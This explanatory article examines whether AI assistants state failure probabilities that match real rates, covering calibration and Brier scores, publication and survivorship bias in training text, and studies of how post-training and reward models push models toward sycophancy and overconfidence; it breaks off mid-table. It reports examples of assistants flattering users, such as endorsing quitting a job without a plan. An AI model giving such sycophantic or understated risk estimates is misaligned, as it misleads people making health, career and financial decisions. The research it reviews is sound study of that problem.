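# Do language models give advice that matches real failure rates?

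## What it means for advice to match real failure rates

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot about risky decisions, like whether to accept a treatment, buy a stock or change careers. A user might write, "I'm 34, I have a year of savings, and I want to leave my job to start a software company. Should I?" The answer depends partly on things only the user knows, such as how much they would miss the salary, and partly on how often such companies fail. Advice matches real failure rates when the chance of failure that an assistant states, or leads the user to assume, agrees with how often people fail at the same attempt. An assistant can overstate or understate that chance. One suspected cause of error is the text language models learn from, since people may write less about failures than about successes.

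### How often people ask

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the narrowest count. The company, which makes Claude, sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and had 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people sought personal guidance, which meant asking what they themselves should do rather than asking for facts or general opinions. Health and wellness made up 27% of these guidance conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

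OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT are much larger, and looser. In January 2026, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* reported that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week. By July, more than 300 million people a week were asking health-related questions, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 200 million people a month ask about budgets, investments and plans. Many of these people want to decode a lab result or trim their spending, and answering them doesn't involve a failure rate.

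Microsoft's *Copilot Health Usage Report* (2026) found that, of more than 500,000 health conversations in January 2026, nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions, while 40% sought general information. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts "practical guidance" at around 29% of use, but that broad category includes workout plans and tutoring. None of these figures isolates the questions that depend on a chance of failure, though Anthropic's 6% comes closest.

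### Base rates, calibration and discrimination

A sensible starting point for a would-be founder is the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. The comparable cases are called the reference class. The founder could use software companies with first-time founders or all new businesses as the reference class, and their base rates will usually differ.

Suppose 1,000 people ask an adviser the founder's question, all of them go ahead, and 800 of their companies fail. (The numbers are invented; real failure rates vary by industry and country.) Suppose also that 700 of the founders have weak plans, and 665 of them (95%) fail. The other 300 have strong plans, and 135 of them (45%) fail.

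Advice matches real failure rates when it is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. About 30% of the founders who hear 30% should fail, and about 90% of those who hear 90%. Checking this takes a large set of forecasts, because one company's fate cannot show whether "80%" was the right thing to tell its founder. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see many likely events fail to happen. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a review of the field, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a forecast of 0.7, which is calibrated only in aggregate, so about 30% of such events should not happen.

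Average calibration is a weaker standard, which requires only that the mean stated probability equal the overall share of failures, here 80%. Discrimination is a separate skill, the ability to give higher probabilities to the companies that go on to fail, whatever the overall level. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed company had received a higher stated chance of failure than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

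Four advisers show that advice can have one of these properties without another. The last column gives the Brier score, an overall measure of error that is explained later. Lower scores are better.

| Adviser | Failure chance given to weak plans | Failure chance given to strong plans | Mean | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 10% | 24% | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Constant | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
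| Coin-tosser | 100% or 60%, at random | 100% or 60%, at random | 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Well-informed | 95% | 45% | 80% | 0.83 | 0.11 |

The optimistic adviser ranks founders exactly as well as the well-informed one, but expects 240 failures when 800 occur. Somebody with a weak plan is told the chance of failure is 30% when it is really 95%, and may well quit their job because of that estimate.

The constant adviser is calibrated in the full sense, because 80% of the founders who hear 80% fail. But this adviser gives everyone the same answer, so founders can't learn from it whether their own plan is better than most. The coin-tosser is calibrated only on average, because 80% of founders fail whether they hear 100% or 60%.

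Like the optimist, real models can rank cases well but give probabilities at the wrong level, either too high or too low. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 language models ten facts about a US survey respondent and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They took each model's probabilities from the weight it put on two multiple-choice answers. The assistant version of Meta's Llama 3 70B reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, fitted to 1.5 million census records. But Llama's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 27 percentage points on average, compared with 3 for the regression. These models are now old and their scores are no guide to current assistants, but they show that a test of ranking can miss a large error in level.

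### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability of failure and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a survival as 0. An adviser who tells a founder that the company has a 30% chance of failure scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on that case if it fails and 0.09 if it survives.

Now let p be the true failure rate in a group of founders and q the probability that the adviser reports to all of them. A share p of them fail, and each failure scores (q − 1)². The remaining 1 − p survive and score q² each. The expected score is therefore

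p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The adviser controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and grows with the square of the error. The second term comes from the uncertainty that remains even if the adviser knows the true rate. Because the expected score is lowest at q = p, an adviser who wants a good score should report the rate they believe. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

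For the constant adviser, q and p are both 0.8, so the first term is zero and the score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For the optimist's weak plans, q is 0.3 and p is 0.95, so the score is 0.4225 + 0.0475 = 0.47. The strong plans score 0.37, and the weighted average is 0.44. The constant adviser, who cannot tell founders apart, therefore does much better than the optimist, who can but whose numbers are far too low. The well-informed adviser gets below 0.16 by splitting the founders into groups whose outcomes are less uncertain on average.

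Interpreting a Brier score also requires a baseline, such as the score from always forecasting the base rate. That forecast would score 0.16 on these startups and 0.25 on an event that happens half the time, so a score of 0.20 is worse than the baseline for the startups but better than the baseline for the other event.

### Why the direction of error needs its own measure

The Brier score squares errors, so it doesn't show whether advice is too optimistic or too pessimistic. If 80% of companies fail, an adviser who tells everybody their chance of failure is 70% has a Brier score of 0.17, and so does one who tells everybody it is 90%. The first makes an optimistic error, meaning the stated failure probability is below the actual rate, and the second makes a pessimistic one.

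The most common measure of calibration, expected calibration error, has the same limitation. It sorts forecasts into bins by their stated probability, takes the absolute difference between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Both advisers score 10 percentage points.

Some researchers split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, as *V-ECE* (2026) does, but these differ from optimism and pessimism. Overconfidence here means giving too high a probability to whichever outcome the forecaster thinks more likely. If the true failure rate is 80%, an adviser who gives a 95% chance of failure is overconfident and pessimistic. One who says 60% is underconfident and optimistic, and one who says 10% is overconfident and optimistic. So a finding that assistants are overconfident doesn't establish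 whether they make founders too hopeful.

The simple remedy is to keep the sign of the error by subtracting the observed failure rate from the mean stated one, which gives 24 − 80 = −56 points for the optimist. But signed errors in opposite directions cancel, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes. The coin-tosser is 20 points too high for half the founders and 20 points too low for the rest, so the signed error is zero while the unsigned error is 20 points. A test of advice therefore needs both the signed and unsigned errors.

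In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) test models for optimism or pessimism without using real outcomes. They describe an invented situation to a model and ask for the chance of success, then separately ask for the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100. Their score, Skew, is the sum of the two answers minus 100, and they interpret a positive value as optimism. Across 60 situations, 14 of 16 models had a positive average Skew, including GPT-5.4 (+10.0) and Gemini Pro 3.1 (+4.2). The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative averages.

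Skew measures whether a model's estimates of success and failure add up to 100%, and it is harder to interpret as optimism than the benchmark's name suggests. A model that answers 60% for both scores +20, though it rates success and failure as equally likely. The paper's opening example, 70% for success and 15% for failure, scores −15, which counts as pessimistic, though a founder would find both numbers encouraging. A model that gives our startups a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure scores zero, even though its failure estimate is half the real rate.

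### What counts as failure

Suppose "fail", so far undefined, meant closing within ten years, as 800 of the 1,000 companies did. Only 350 had closed by the end of year three. Perhaps 870 lost money for their investors, including some that are still trading, and 990 never had a large exit, meaning a sale or stock market listing worth more than, say, $100 million. These numbers are also invented, but all four could describe the same 1,000 companies.

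An adviser who tells everyone that their chance of failure is 80% is exactly right if failure means closing within ten years. The same figure is 45 points too pessimistic if it means closing within three years, and 19 points too optimistic if it means missing a large exit. Whether the advice is optimistic depends on which of these the founder had in mind. A venture capital investor, who needs a few very large wins, may care most about the exit. A founder with a year of savings probably cares more about the first three years, and about whether the company will ever pay as well as the old job. Closure is also an imperfect sign of failure, since some owners close a profitable business to retire.

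Medicine has the same difficulty because a treatment can fail when the patient dies, relapses or simply feels no better, and each outcome has its own rate at one year and at five. Xu and colleagues therefore require any forecasting question about an event to include a rule for deciding the outcome and a date for applying it. Everyday advice often has neither, so a claim like "Most startups fail" is hard to mark right or wrong until somebody defines failure and specifies a period.

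### Knowing the rate, applying it and telling the user

To give the founder advice that matches real failure rates, an assistant has to know the general rate for similar companies, adjust it by about as much as the founder's experience, savings and plan warrant, and tell the founder the result in words that leave the right impression. An assistant might know that 80% of such companies close but put this one's chance of closing at 30% after reading an enthusiastic description of the product. Or it might estimate the chance at 80% and write a cheerful launch plan that never mentions the figure.

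Experiments give some reason to keep the three apart. When Cho and Koshiyama put a rate in the question itself ("the acceptance rate is 25%"), every model returned that number. The inconsistencies appeared when models had to work out a probability themselves. These results are only mildly encouraging for corrections that supply the base rate, because copying a number from the question is much easier than adjusting it for a particular founder.

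How researchers ask for a probability also affects how accurate a model appears. In the income experiment, Cruz and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's probabilities were off by 24 points on average when taken from its multiple-choice answers. When they asked the same model to write down a probability, the error fell to 5 points, but its ranking became slightly worse. Xu and colleagues describe research showing that a probe, a simple statistical model that reads a language model's internal activity, can recover better-calibrated probabilities than the language model states. Some of the error may therefore arise when the model turns an internal estimate into an answer.

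A model can fail to tell a user the real risk even when it gives no number. Anthropic's examples of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the cost of accuracy, include agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". That reply contains no probability to score, but the user could reasonably take it to mean that the risk is small. A tester can't tell from such a reply whether the model lacked the general rate, misjudged the case or withheld its estimate. To find out, the tester has to ask for the general rate without the founder's story, then for this founder's chances, and only then for advice.

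## Failures missing from the written record

If an assistant tells the founder that the chance of failure is 30% when it is really 80%, its training text may be part of the reason. A language model gets most of its general knowledge from learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. People tend to write about attempts that worked and leave out many that didn't, so a model that treated this text as a fair sample of the world would overestimate the chance of success.

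There is good evidence that failures are missing from the written record, at least in research, but it is much less certain that language models treat what remains as a fair sample.

### How missing failures change the odds

Let p be the share of attempts that succeed. (In the Brier score formula above, p was the failure rate.) Suppose people write up a share s of the successes and a share f of the failures. Successes then make up

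ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

of all the accounts. Take 1,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed, and suppose people write up 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. That produces 90 accounts of success and 90 of failure. Half of the accounts describe a success, though only one attempt in ten succeeded.

The odds of success among the accounts equal the true odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by s/f. Only the ratio of s to f matters, so a record that covers 1% of all attempts can still give the right success rate if successes and failures are equally likely to be recorded. The table shows the share of accounts that describe a success for different values of s/f.

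| True success rate | s/f = 1/3 | s/f = 3 | s/f = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 8% | 43% | 69% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% | 99% |

In the founder's case, 20% of companies survive. If survivors are three times as likely as failures to be written about, 43% of the accounts describe a survivor, and a model that copied that share would put the chance of failure at 57% instead of 80%. s and f can also stand for the average number of accounts per attempt. The ratio could then be much larger than three, because one famous company may be the subject of thousands of articles.

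Dividing the odds by s/f would undo the distortion, but f depends on failures nobody wrote about, which are hard to count.

### Research that nobody writes up

Counting failures missing from the written record requires a list of attempts that was compiled before the results came in. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in the archive of TESS, a US program that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. They traced the outcomes of 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 and emailed the researchers when they found no sign of a paper.

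Of the 91 experiments with strong results (the data supported all or most of the hypotheses), 56 had appeared in a journal. Of the 48 with null results (the data supported few or none), 10 had. So s was 62% and f was 21%, a ratio of about three. Excluding the 82 experiments with mixed results, strong results made up 65% of the experiments and 85% of the published ones.

Null results went missing mainly because researchers didn't write them up, and journal editors had little to do with it. Researchers never wrote up 31 of the 48 null results, compared with 4 of the 91 strong ones. Once a paper was written, the strength of its results had no significant relationship with whether it was published. Franco and colleagues also classified 26 emails from researchers who had abandoned null results. Fifteen believed such results had no chance of publication, and nine had given priority to other projects.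 The other two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples, so the published record contains their successes but not their earlier failures.

A ratio of three would make a true success rate of 10% look like 25%, a serious distortion but well below the 50% in the example. The ratio may be higher elsewhere because, as Franco and colleagues point out, TESS researchers had gone to some trouble to win their grants and so had more reason than most to publish whatever they found.

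Studies that start from published papers cover far more research, but they can't count results that were never published. *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (Fanelli, 2012) examined over 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 whose authors said they had tested a hypothesis. The share reporting support for the hypothesis grew by over 22%. "Disappearing" may be too strong a word, because negative results were also increasing, though more slowly than positive ones. *A surge of p-values between 0.040 and 0.049 in recent decades*, a reply to Fanelli's paper, counted abstracts from 1990 to 2014 with results just on either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Results that narrowly missed the threshold became 4.3 times as common, while results that narrowly passed it became 13.9 times as common.

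A high share of positive results could mean that failures go unpublished, or that researchers are good at choosing hypotheses likely to be true. To help distinguish these explanations, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

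If selective publication explained the whole difference, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely to appear as a negative one, ten times the ratio in the TESS data. Some of the gap probably has other causes. Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports may contain fewer false positives, which researchers can produce by trying several analyses until one gives a positive result. Researchers may also prefer the format for hypotheses they are less sure about.

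The formula ignores false positives, which put failures into the record as successes. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes a measure that includes them, called the "null result gap". It is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or hold up when other researchers repeat the study. For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at about 92% and takes the second, 36%, from a project that repeated 100 studies, which gives a gap of about 56 percentage points. Chauhan also argues that AI systems that search for papers, summarize them and judge the results could multiply the distortion by 2.18. That factor is the product of three multipliers that Chauhan chose after reading related research, not a result from testing a model.

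### Companies that disappear

The founder's question concerns companies, where the same problem is called survivorship bias, the error that comes from studying only the cases that lasted or succeeded. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that people who want to learn from other organizations mostly see the survivors, after many others have been eliminated. Books and the business press then concentrate on the most successful survivors.

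Missing failures can also distort beliefs about what causes success. Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a seminar where Denrell heard that serial entrepreneurs are unusually persistent and can win support for ideas that most people doubt. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would require the same qualities.

Suppose 100 bold founders each stake everything on a risky idea, and 20 build large companies while 80 go out of business. Of another 100 founders who proceed cautiously, 5 build large companies, 75 end up with small profitable ones and 20 go out of business. Bold founders then account for 20 of the 25 large companies, but also for 80 of the 100 failures. Somebody who reads only about the large companies may conclude that boldness is the way to succeed.

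A model trained on such accounts could give the correct general failure rate and still misjudge the founder's chances. If the founder writes that they have put in all their savings and never give up, the model may raise its estimate when it should lower it. Accounts of failed companies wouldn't necessarily correct this. In Krakovsky's article, Denrell observes that people call a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly. A new founder who reads that a failed company's decisions were reckless may therefore not notice that their own plan is similar.

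Denrell's argument is about human managers, and s/f is harder to estimate for companies than for the TESS experiments. Official registers can list companies that closed, but many people drop a business idea before they register anything.

### Why people report some outcomes and not others

The missing failures in research and business are examples of a more general pattern. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. In counts from about a trillion words of web text, they found "won the race" 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. They also used a program to extract general facts from various collections of text. Almost a million of the results were that a person may have eyes,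 and fewer than 1,600 were that a person may have a spleen.

They say this is mainly because people leave out what they expect readers to know already and choose subjects that will interest them. So we rarely mention how many legs a man has unless he has only one.

Neither reason always favors success, so the hypothesis doesn't predict optimism everywhere. In the United States in 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but writers on the web mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. They also mentioned murder more often than hugging, and being late far more often than being on time. People seem to write too much about some outcomes partly because those outcomes are unusual. They may write more about startups that succeed, since most fail, and more about complications in routine operations, since most go well. A model that copied the balance of accounts of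 routine operations would be too pessimistic about them.

Modern models learn from much more text than Gordon and Van Durme had. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether quantity alone solves the problem for vision-language models, which work with both images and text. People who caption a photo seldom say how many objects it shows, where the objects are relative to each other, what is absent, or what happened before or after. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images, actually described a spatial relation.

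The researchers then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, which varied in size and amount of training. Larger models with more data did no better on questions about space and time, and only slightly better on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Asking people to include what was absent from a picture worked better. With that instruction, 52% of captions did so, compared with 2% under a standard instruction.

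These results suggest that adding more of the same text won't supply what its writers habitually leave out, but they don't show that reporting bias is permanent. OpenAI's o1, an older model whose training data is not public, scored over 97% on spatial questions and 97% on temporal questions, though only 65% on negation. Failure rates are also more widely published than the details missing from captions. Many people publish the share of startups that close, while hardly anyone publishes the number of people in a particular photo.

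### Can models learn the rate anyway?

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, makes the most direct case that models pick up the bias in the written record. Lee argues that a model trained mainly on papers with positive results learns a picture of science in which most experiments succeed, and may misjudge which lines of research are worth pursuing. Such a model might also be a poor peer reviewer, because its training data contains few examples of failure. Lee wants researchers to publish their failures so that people and models can learn from them. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) raises a similar concern about investing, where survivorship bias in the training text can give a model systematic preferences.

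One objection is that a model can learn a failure rate from a single statistic instead of counting stories. That statistic can cover thousands of attempts that nobody described individually. Lee's paper, for example, cites a finding that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials are never approved, and this finding comes from the same scientific literature that Lee considers too positive. A model will also have seen the claim "most startups fail" many times. An assistant that can search the web may not need to remember the figure.

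Ordinary sentences also contain clues about what usually happens. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, an article that presents a restaurant's tenth anniversary as remarkable implies that most restaurants don't last that long. Learning such implications would help a model predict text, even though both examples literally describe things going right.

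This objection is strong for well-known rates but weaker for narrow reference classes. For example, there may be no published failure rate for first-time founders who sell scheduling software to dentists, so a model asked about one of them has to generalize from related statistics and the stories in its training data. Missing failures could distort its answer more in such cases.

### Lee's two experiments

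Lee proposes two experiments but ran neither, and describes the paper as a conceptual framework without empirical validation.

The first experiment would use 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Several models would estimate each trial's chance of success using only what was known when it began, such as the drug, the disease and the design. Lee expects them to give failed trials "systematically higher success probabilities".

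Lee's proposed experiment needs a change to test for optimism, because looking only at failed trials could make a calibrated model seem too hopeful. If 40% of trials succeed and a model gives every trial a 40% chance, the model is calibrated, but the trials that failed will still have received a 40% chance of success. The AUC, which Lee would also report, doesn't help because it measures only how well the model ranks trials. The experiment should compare the mean forecast for all trials with the share that succeeded, which its data would allow.

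The second experiment would test whether information about past failures improves the forecasts. Models would receive either no extra context, related trials that succeeded, related trials that failed, or both. A fifth condition would add the cause of each failure, distinguishing flawed methods, sound studies that found no effect, and unclear cases. The number of failed trials would range from 10 to 200. Lee expects forecasts to be worse with successes alone than with no context, and best in the fifth condition.

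Here too Lee plans to measure AUC, which depends only on how the forecasts are ranked and so could miss the main effect. Showing the model two hundred failed trials might lower every forecast by 30 points without changing the ranking. That could make the forecasts better or worse, depending on how far off they were to begin with. Supplying successes and failures in their true proportions would also reveal the base rate, so any improvement might come from knowing the base rate rather than from the details of the failures.

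*CT Open* (2026), a platform for predicting clinical trial outcomes, has a design similar to both experiments. Models estimate the probability that a trial will meet a particular endpoint by showing a statistically significant improvement over the control group. Some prompts include similar past trials. Comparing the average forecast with the share of endpoints met would address Lee's first question directly.

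### Results that bear on the hypothesis

Two other studies from late 2026 found errors in the opposite direction from what Lee expects, though neither measured quite what Lee had in mind. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, whether Phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion, and all four models' average estimates were below the actual rate of 75%. But a trial can run to completion and find that the drug doesn't work. Fezzi's main sample was also selected, since it contained only trials with posted results.

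*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 on biological hypotheses, such as that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells. The models received the results of up to 16 related experiments, but not the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis. Both distinguished true hypotheses from false ones better than chance, but the probabilities they gave were too low overall.

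A model that overestimates how often experiments succeed should have given probabilities that were too high. However, the researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were true, while the data they drew on was not balanced this way. If true hypotheses are rarer in ordinary research, the models' low probabilities might be about right there. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration, which fits this explanation. The study is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that models overestimate how often experiments succeed.

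Even a clear optimistic error wouldn't show that missing failures had caused it. Comparing fields would give stronger evidence, because if missing failures are the cause, optimistic errors should be larger where people document failures less. Lee suggests comparing the share of positive results in journals with the success rate in trial registries across several medical subfields, then checking whether models make larger errors where the gap is wider. Neither Fezzi nor Igoe and colleagues did this. The results would need careful interpretation, because fields that document failures poorly probably also publish fewer reliable statistics, and a model could make errors there because it had no reliable number to learn.

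If failures missing from the written record are the main reason assistants underestimate failure rates, the error should appear before post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. A pretrained model has only learned to predict text, so it has already absorbed any bias in the record. If its failure rates are about right and those from the assistant made from it are too low, missing failures can't be the main cause.

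## How post-training changes the odds a model states

Given the founder's question, a pretrained model might continue with an answer or with more questions like those on a startup forum. Post-training changes this in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies to users' requests. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and developers train the model to write replies more like the preferred ones. Many developers use a separate reward model for this, which scores a reply by predicting how much people would like it. Some add a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

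If people prefer encouraging replies, preference training could make an assistant understate failure rates that the pretrained model stated accurately. There is little evidence that this happens, partly because most studies of post-training measure agreement or confidence rather than stated chances of failure.

### Why rewarding encouragement lowers the stated rate

Let p again be the true failure rate in a group of founders and q the rate the model states. The only part of the expected Brier score that the model can change is (q − p)². Now suppose that people also like good news, so training adds a penalty of kq, where k is the strength of the reward for encouragement. Training then minimizes

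(q − p)² + kq.

The slope of this expression is 2(q − p) + k, which is zero when q = p − k/2. With p = 0.8 and k = 0.2, the best report is 0.7. The combined score is no longer a proper scoring rule, because the model scores better by understating the risk than by reporting the true rate.

Every estimate of the chance of failure falls by the same amount, k/2, unless that would take it below zero. If k/2 is 10 percentage points, founders with weak plans are told 85% instead of 95%, and those with strong plans are told 35% instead of 45%. The ranking of the plans doesn't change, so a test that used only the AUC, which measures ranking, would miss the error.

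This calculation may give accuracy too much weight, because a person comparing two replies can't look up whether the founder's company will fail. If the accuracy term has a weight of w, the best report is p − k/(2w). With w = 0.25 and the same k, the founder gets a figure of 40% instead of 70%. A mild preference for good news can therefore cause a large error when nobody checks the forecasts.

A developer worried about harmful medical or financial advice might instead reward caution, which makes k negative and the stated failure rate too high. People might also reward confidence, whether the news is good or bad. Suppose training adds a reward of c times the distance between q and 50%. The report that earns the most reward then moves c/2 further from 50%, so with c = 0.2 and no reward for encouragement, the model would report an 80% failure rate as 90%.

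With both rewards at 0.2, the two effects cancel for the founder, and the model gives the correct figure of 80%. For a treatment that fails 30% of the time, the effects add up, and the model tells the patient 10%. A developer who tested the model only on startups would miss this error.

### What reward models favor

No study discussed here measures k, but several measure the related reward for agreeing with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze an idealized form of preference training that multiplies each reply's probability by exp(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. They prove that agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies tend to have larger multipliers.

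Suppose a pretrained model endorses a founder's plan in 40% of its replies, and post-training rewards endorsement enough to triple its odds. The odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1, so the trained model endorses the plan about 67% of the time. If the pretrained model endorsed the plan in 1% of its replies, the same reward would raise that to about 3%. The effect of a reward therefore depends heavily on what the pretrained model already tends to write.

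Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user leans toward a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the highest-reward reply from a larger set, sycophantic replies became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

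The human judgments behind such rewards also favor agreement only weakly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In all three collections, the most common result was that the two replies tied on agreeableness. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

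There were exceptions. For moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to study diverse values. Training on Chatbot Arena may therefore produce a more sycophantic assistant than training on Community Alignment.

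Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using another model as the judge. They searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, likely to make a judge favor sycophantic replies. Claude Opus wrote the grading instructions, and those for supportiveness penalized replies that "challenge the user's position". After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge emphasized these values, 37.9% with a neutral judge and 36.9% when the judge favored the opposite values. That is a small effect for instructions selected to produce one, although longer training might have increased it. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

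The evidence that post-training rewards confidence is more consistent. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to replies, so that the same reply appeared once with a score of 7 to 10 and once with a score of 0 to 3. Reward models consistently preferred the confident version, even when the reply was the worse of two. The researchers also found that Llama 3 8B and Tülu 2 7B gave a wide range of confidence scores on multiple-choice questions before preference training and mostly high scores afterward.

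These scores measured the models' confidence in their own answers, not their optimism, so Leng and colleagues' results give some support for c in the calculation above but none for k.

### Where in training sycophancy arises

Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this with three models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. One of its three tests is particularly close to the founder's situation. It measures how often a model's reply to somebody seeking advice comforts them, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The table gives the average percentage of replies that did so.

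| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Across all three tests and models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

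The results of the other two tests were more mixed. Pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions 71–72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, and the final models did so 92–94% of the time. OLMo 3's largest increase came in its last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. On math and medical questions, the pretrained models abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user 59–78% of the time, and all three models did so less often after supervised fine-tuning.

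These results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause. Yang and colleagues point out that stronger models, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning. A small model could therefore learn to please people by imitating a model that people had rewarded for pleasing them. All three models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

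*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) attributes more of this behavior to post-training as a whole. Researchers tested five families of models with misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by the user. In every family except Qwen, the pretrained version switched to match the cue on only about 0.2–4% as many test items as the post-trained version. This is hard to reconcile with the high rates of giving in that Yang and colleagues found in pretrained models, though the two teams used different tests. The study compares models only before and after post-training, so it can't show which stage is responsible.

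Sycophancy can make advice more or less hopeful, depending on what the user believes. An assistant that agrees with a founder who writes "I'm sure this will work" understates the risk, but one that agrees with "I'll probably fail, won't I?" may overstate it. To find out whether post-training makes models optimistic in general, researchers need questions that don't reveal what the user hopes to hear.

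### OptimismBench before and after post-training

*OptimismBench*, by Cho and Koshiyama, presents ten situations in each of six areas: everyday life, study, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. In one, the owner of a neighborhood clothing store is deciding whether to sell online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online store, and a few regular customers have asked for one. The model estimates the probability that the online store becomes profitable and, separately, the probability that it doesn't.

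The researchers asked each question 5 to 10 times and left out answers of exactly 50. The average Skew (the sum of the two answers minus 100) ranged from +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini both scored +13.1. OpenAI's and Google's smaller models scored higher than their larger ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 (+6.1) also scored higher than Anthropic's two larger models, but Mistral's larger models scored higher than its smaller ones. Differences between models explained 35% of the variation in scores, while the area a situation came from explained only 4%.

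To isolate the effect of post-training, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven pretrained models with the chat versions made from them.

| Model | Skew when pretrained | Skew of chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
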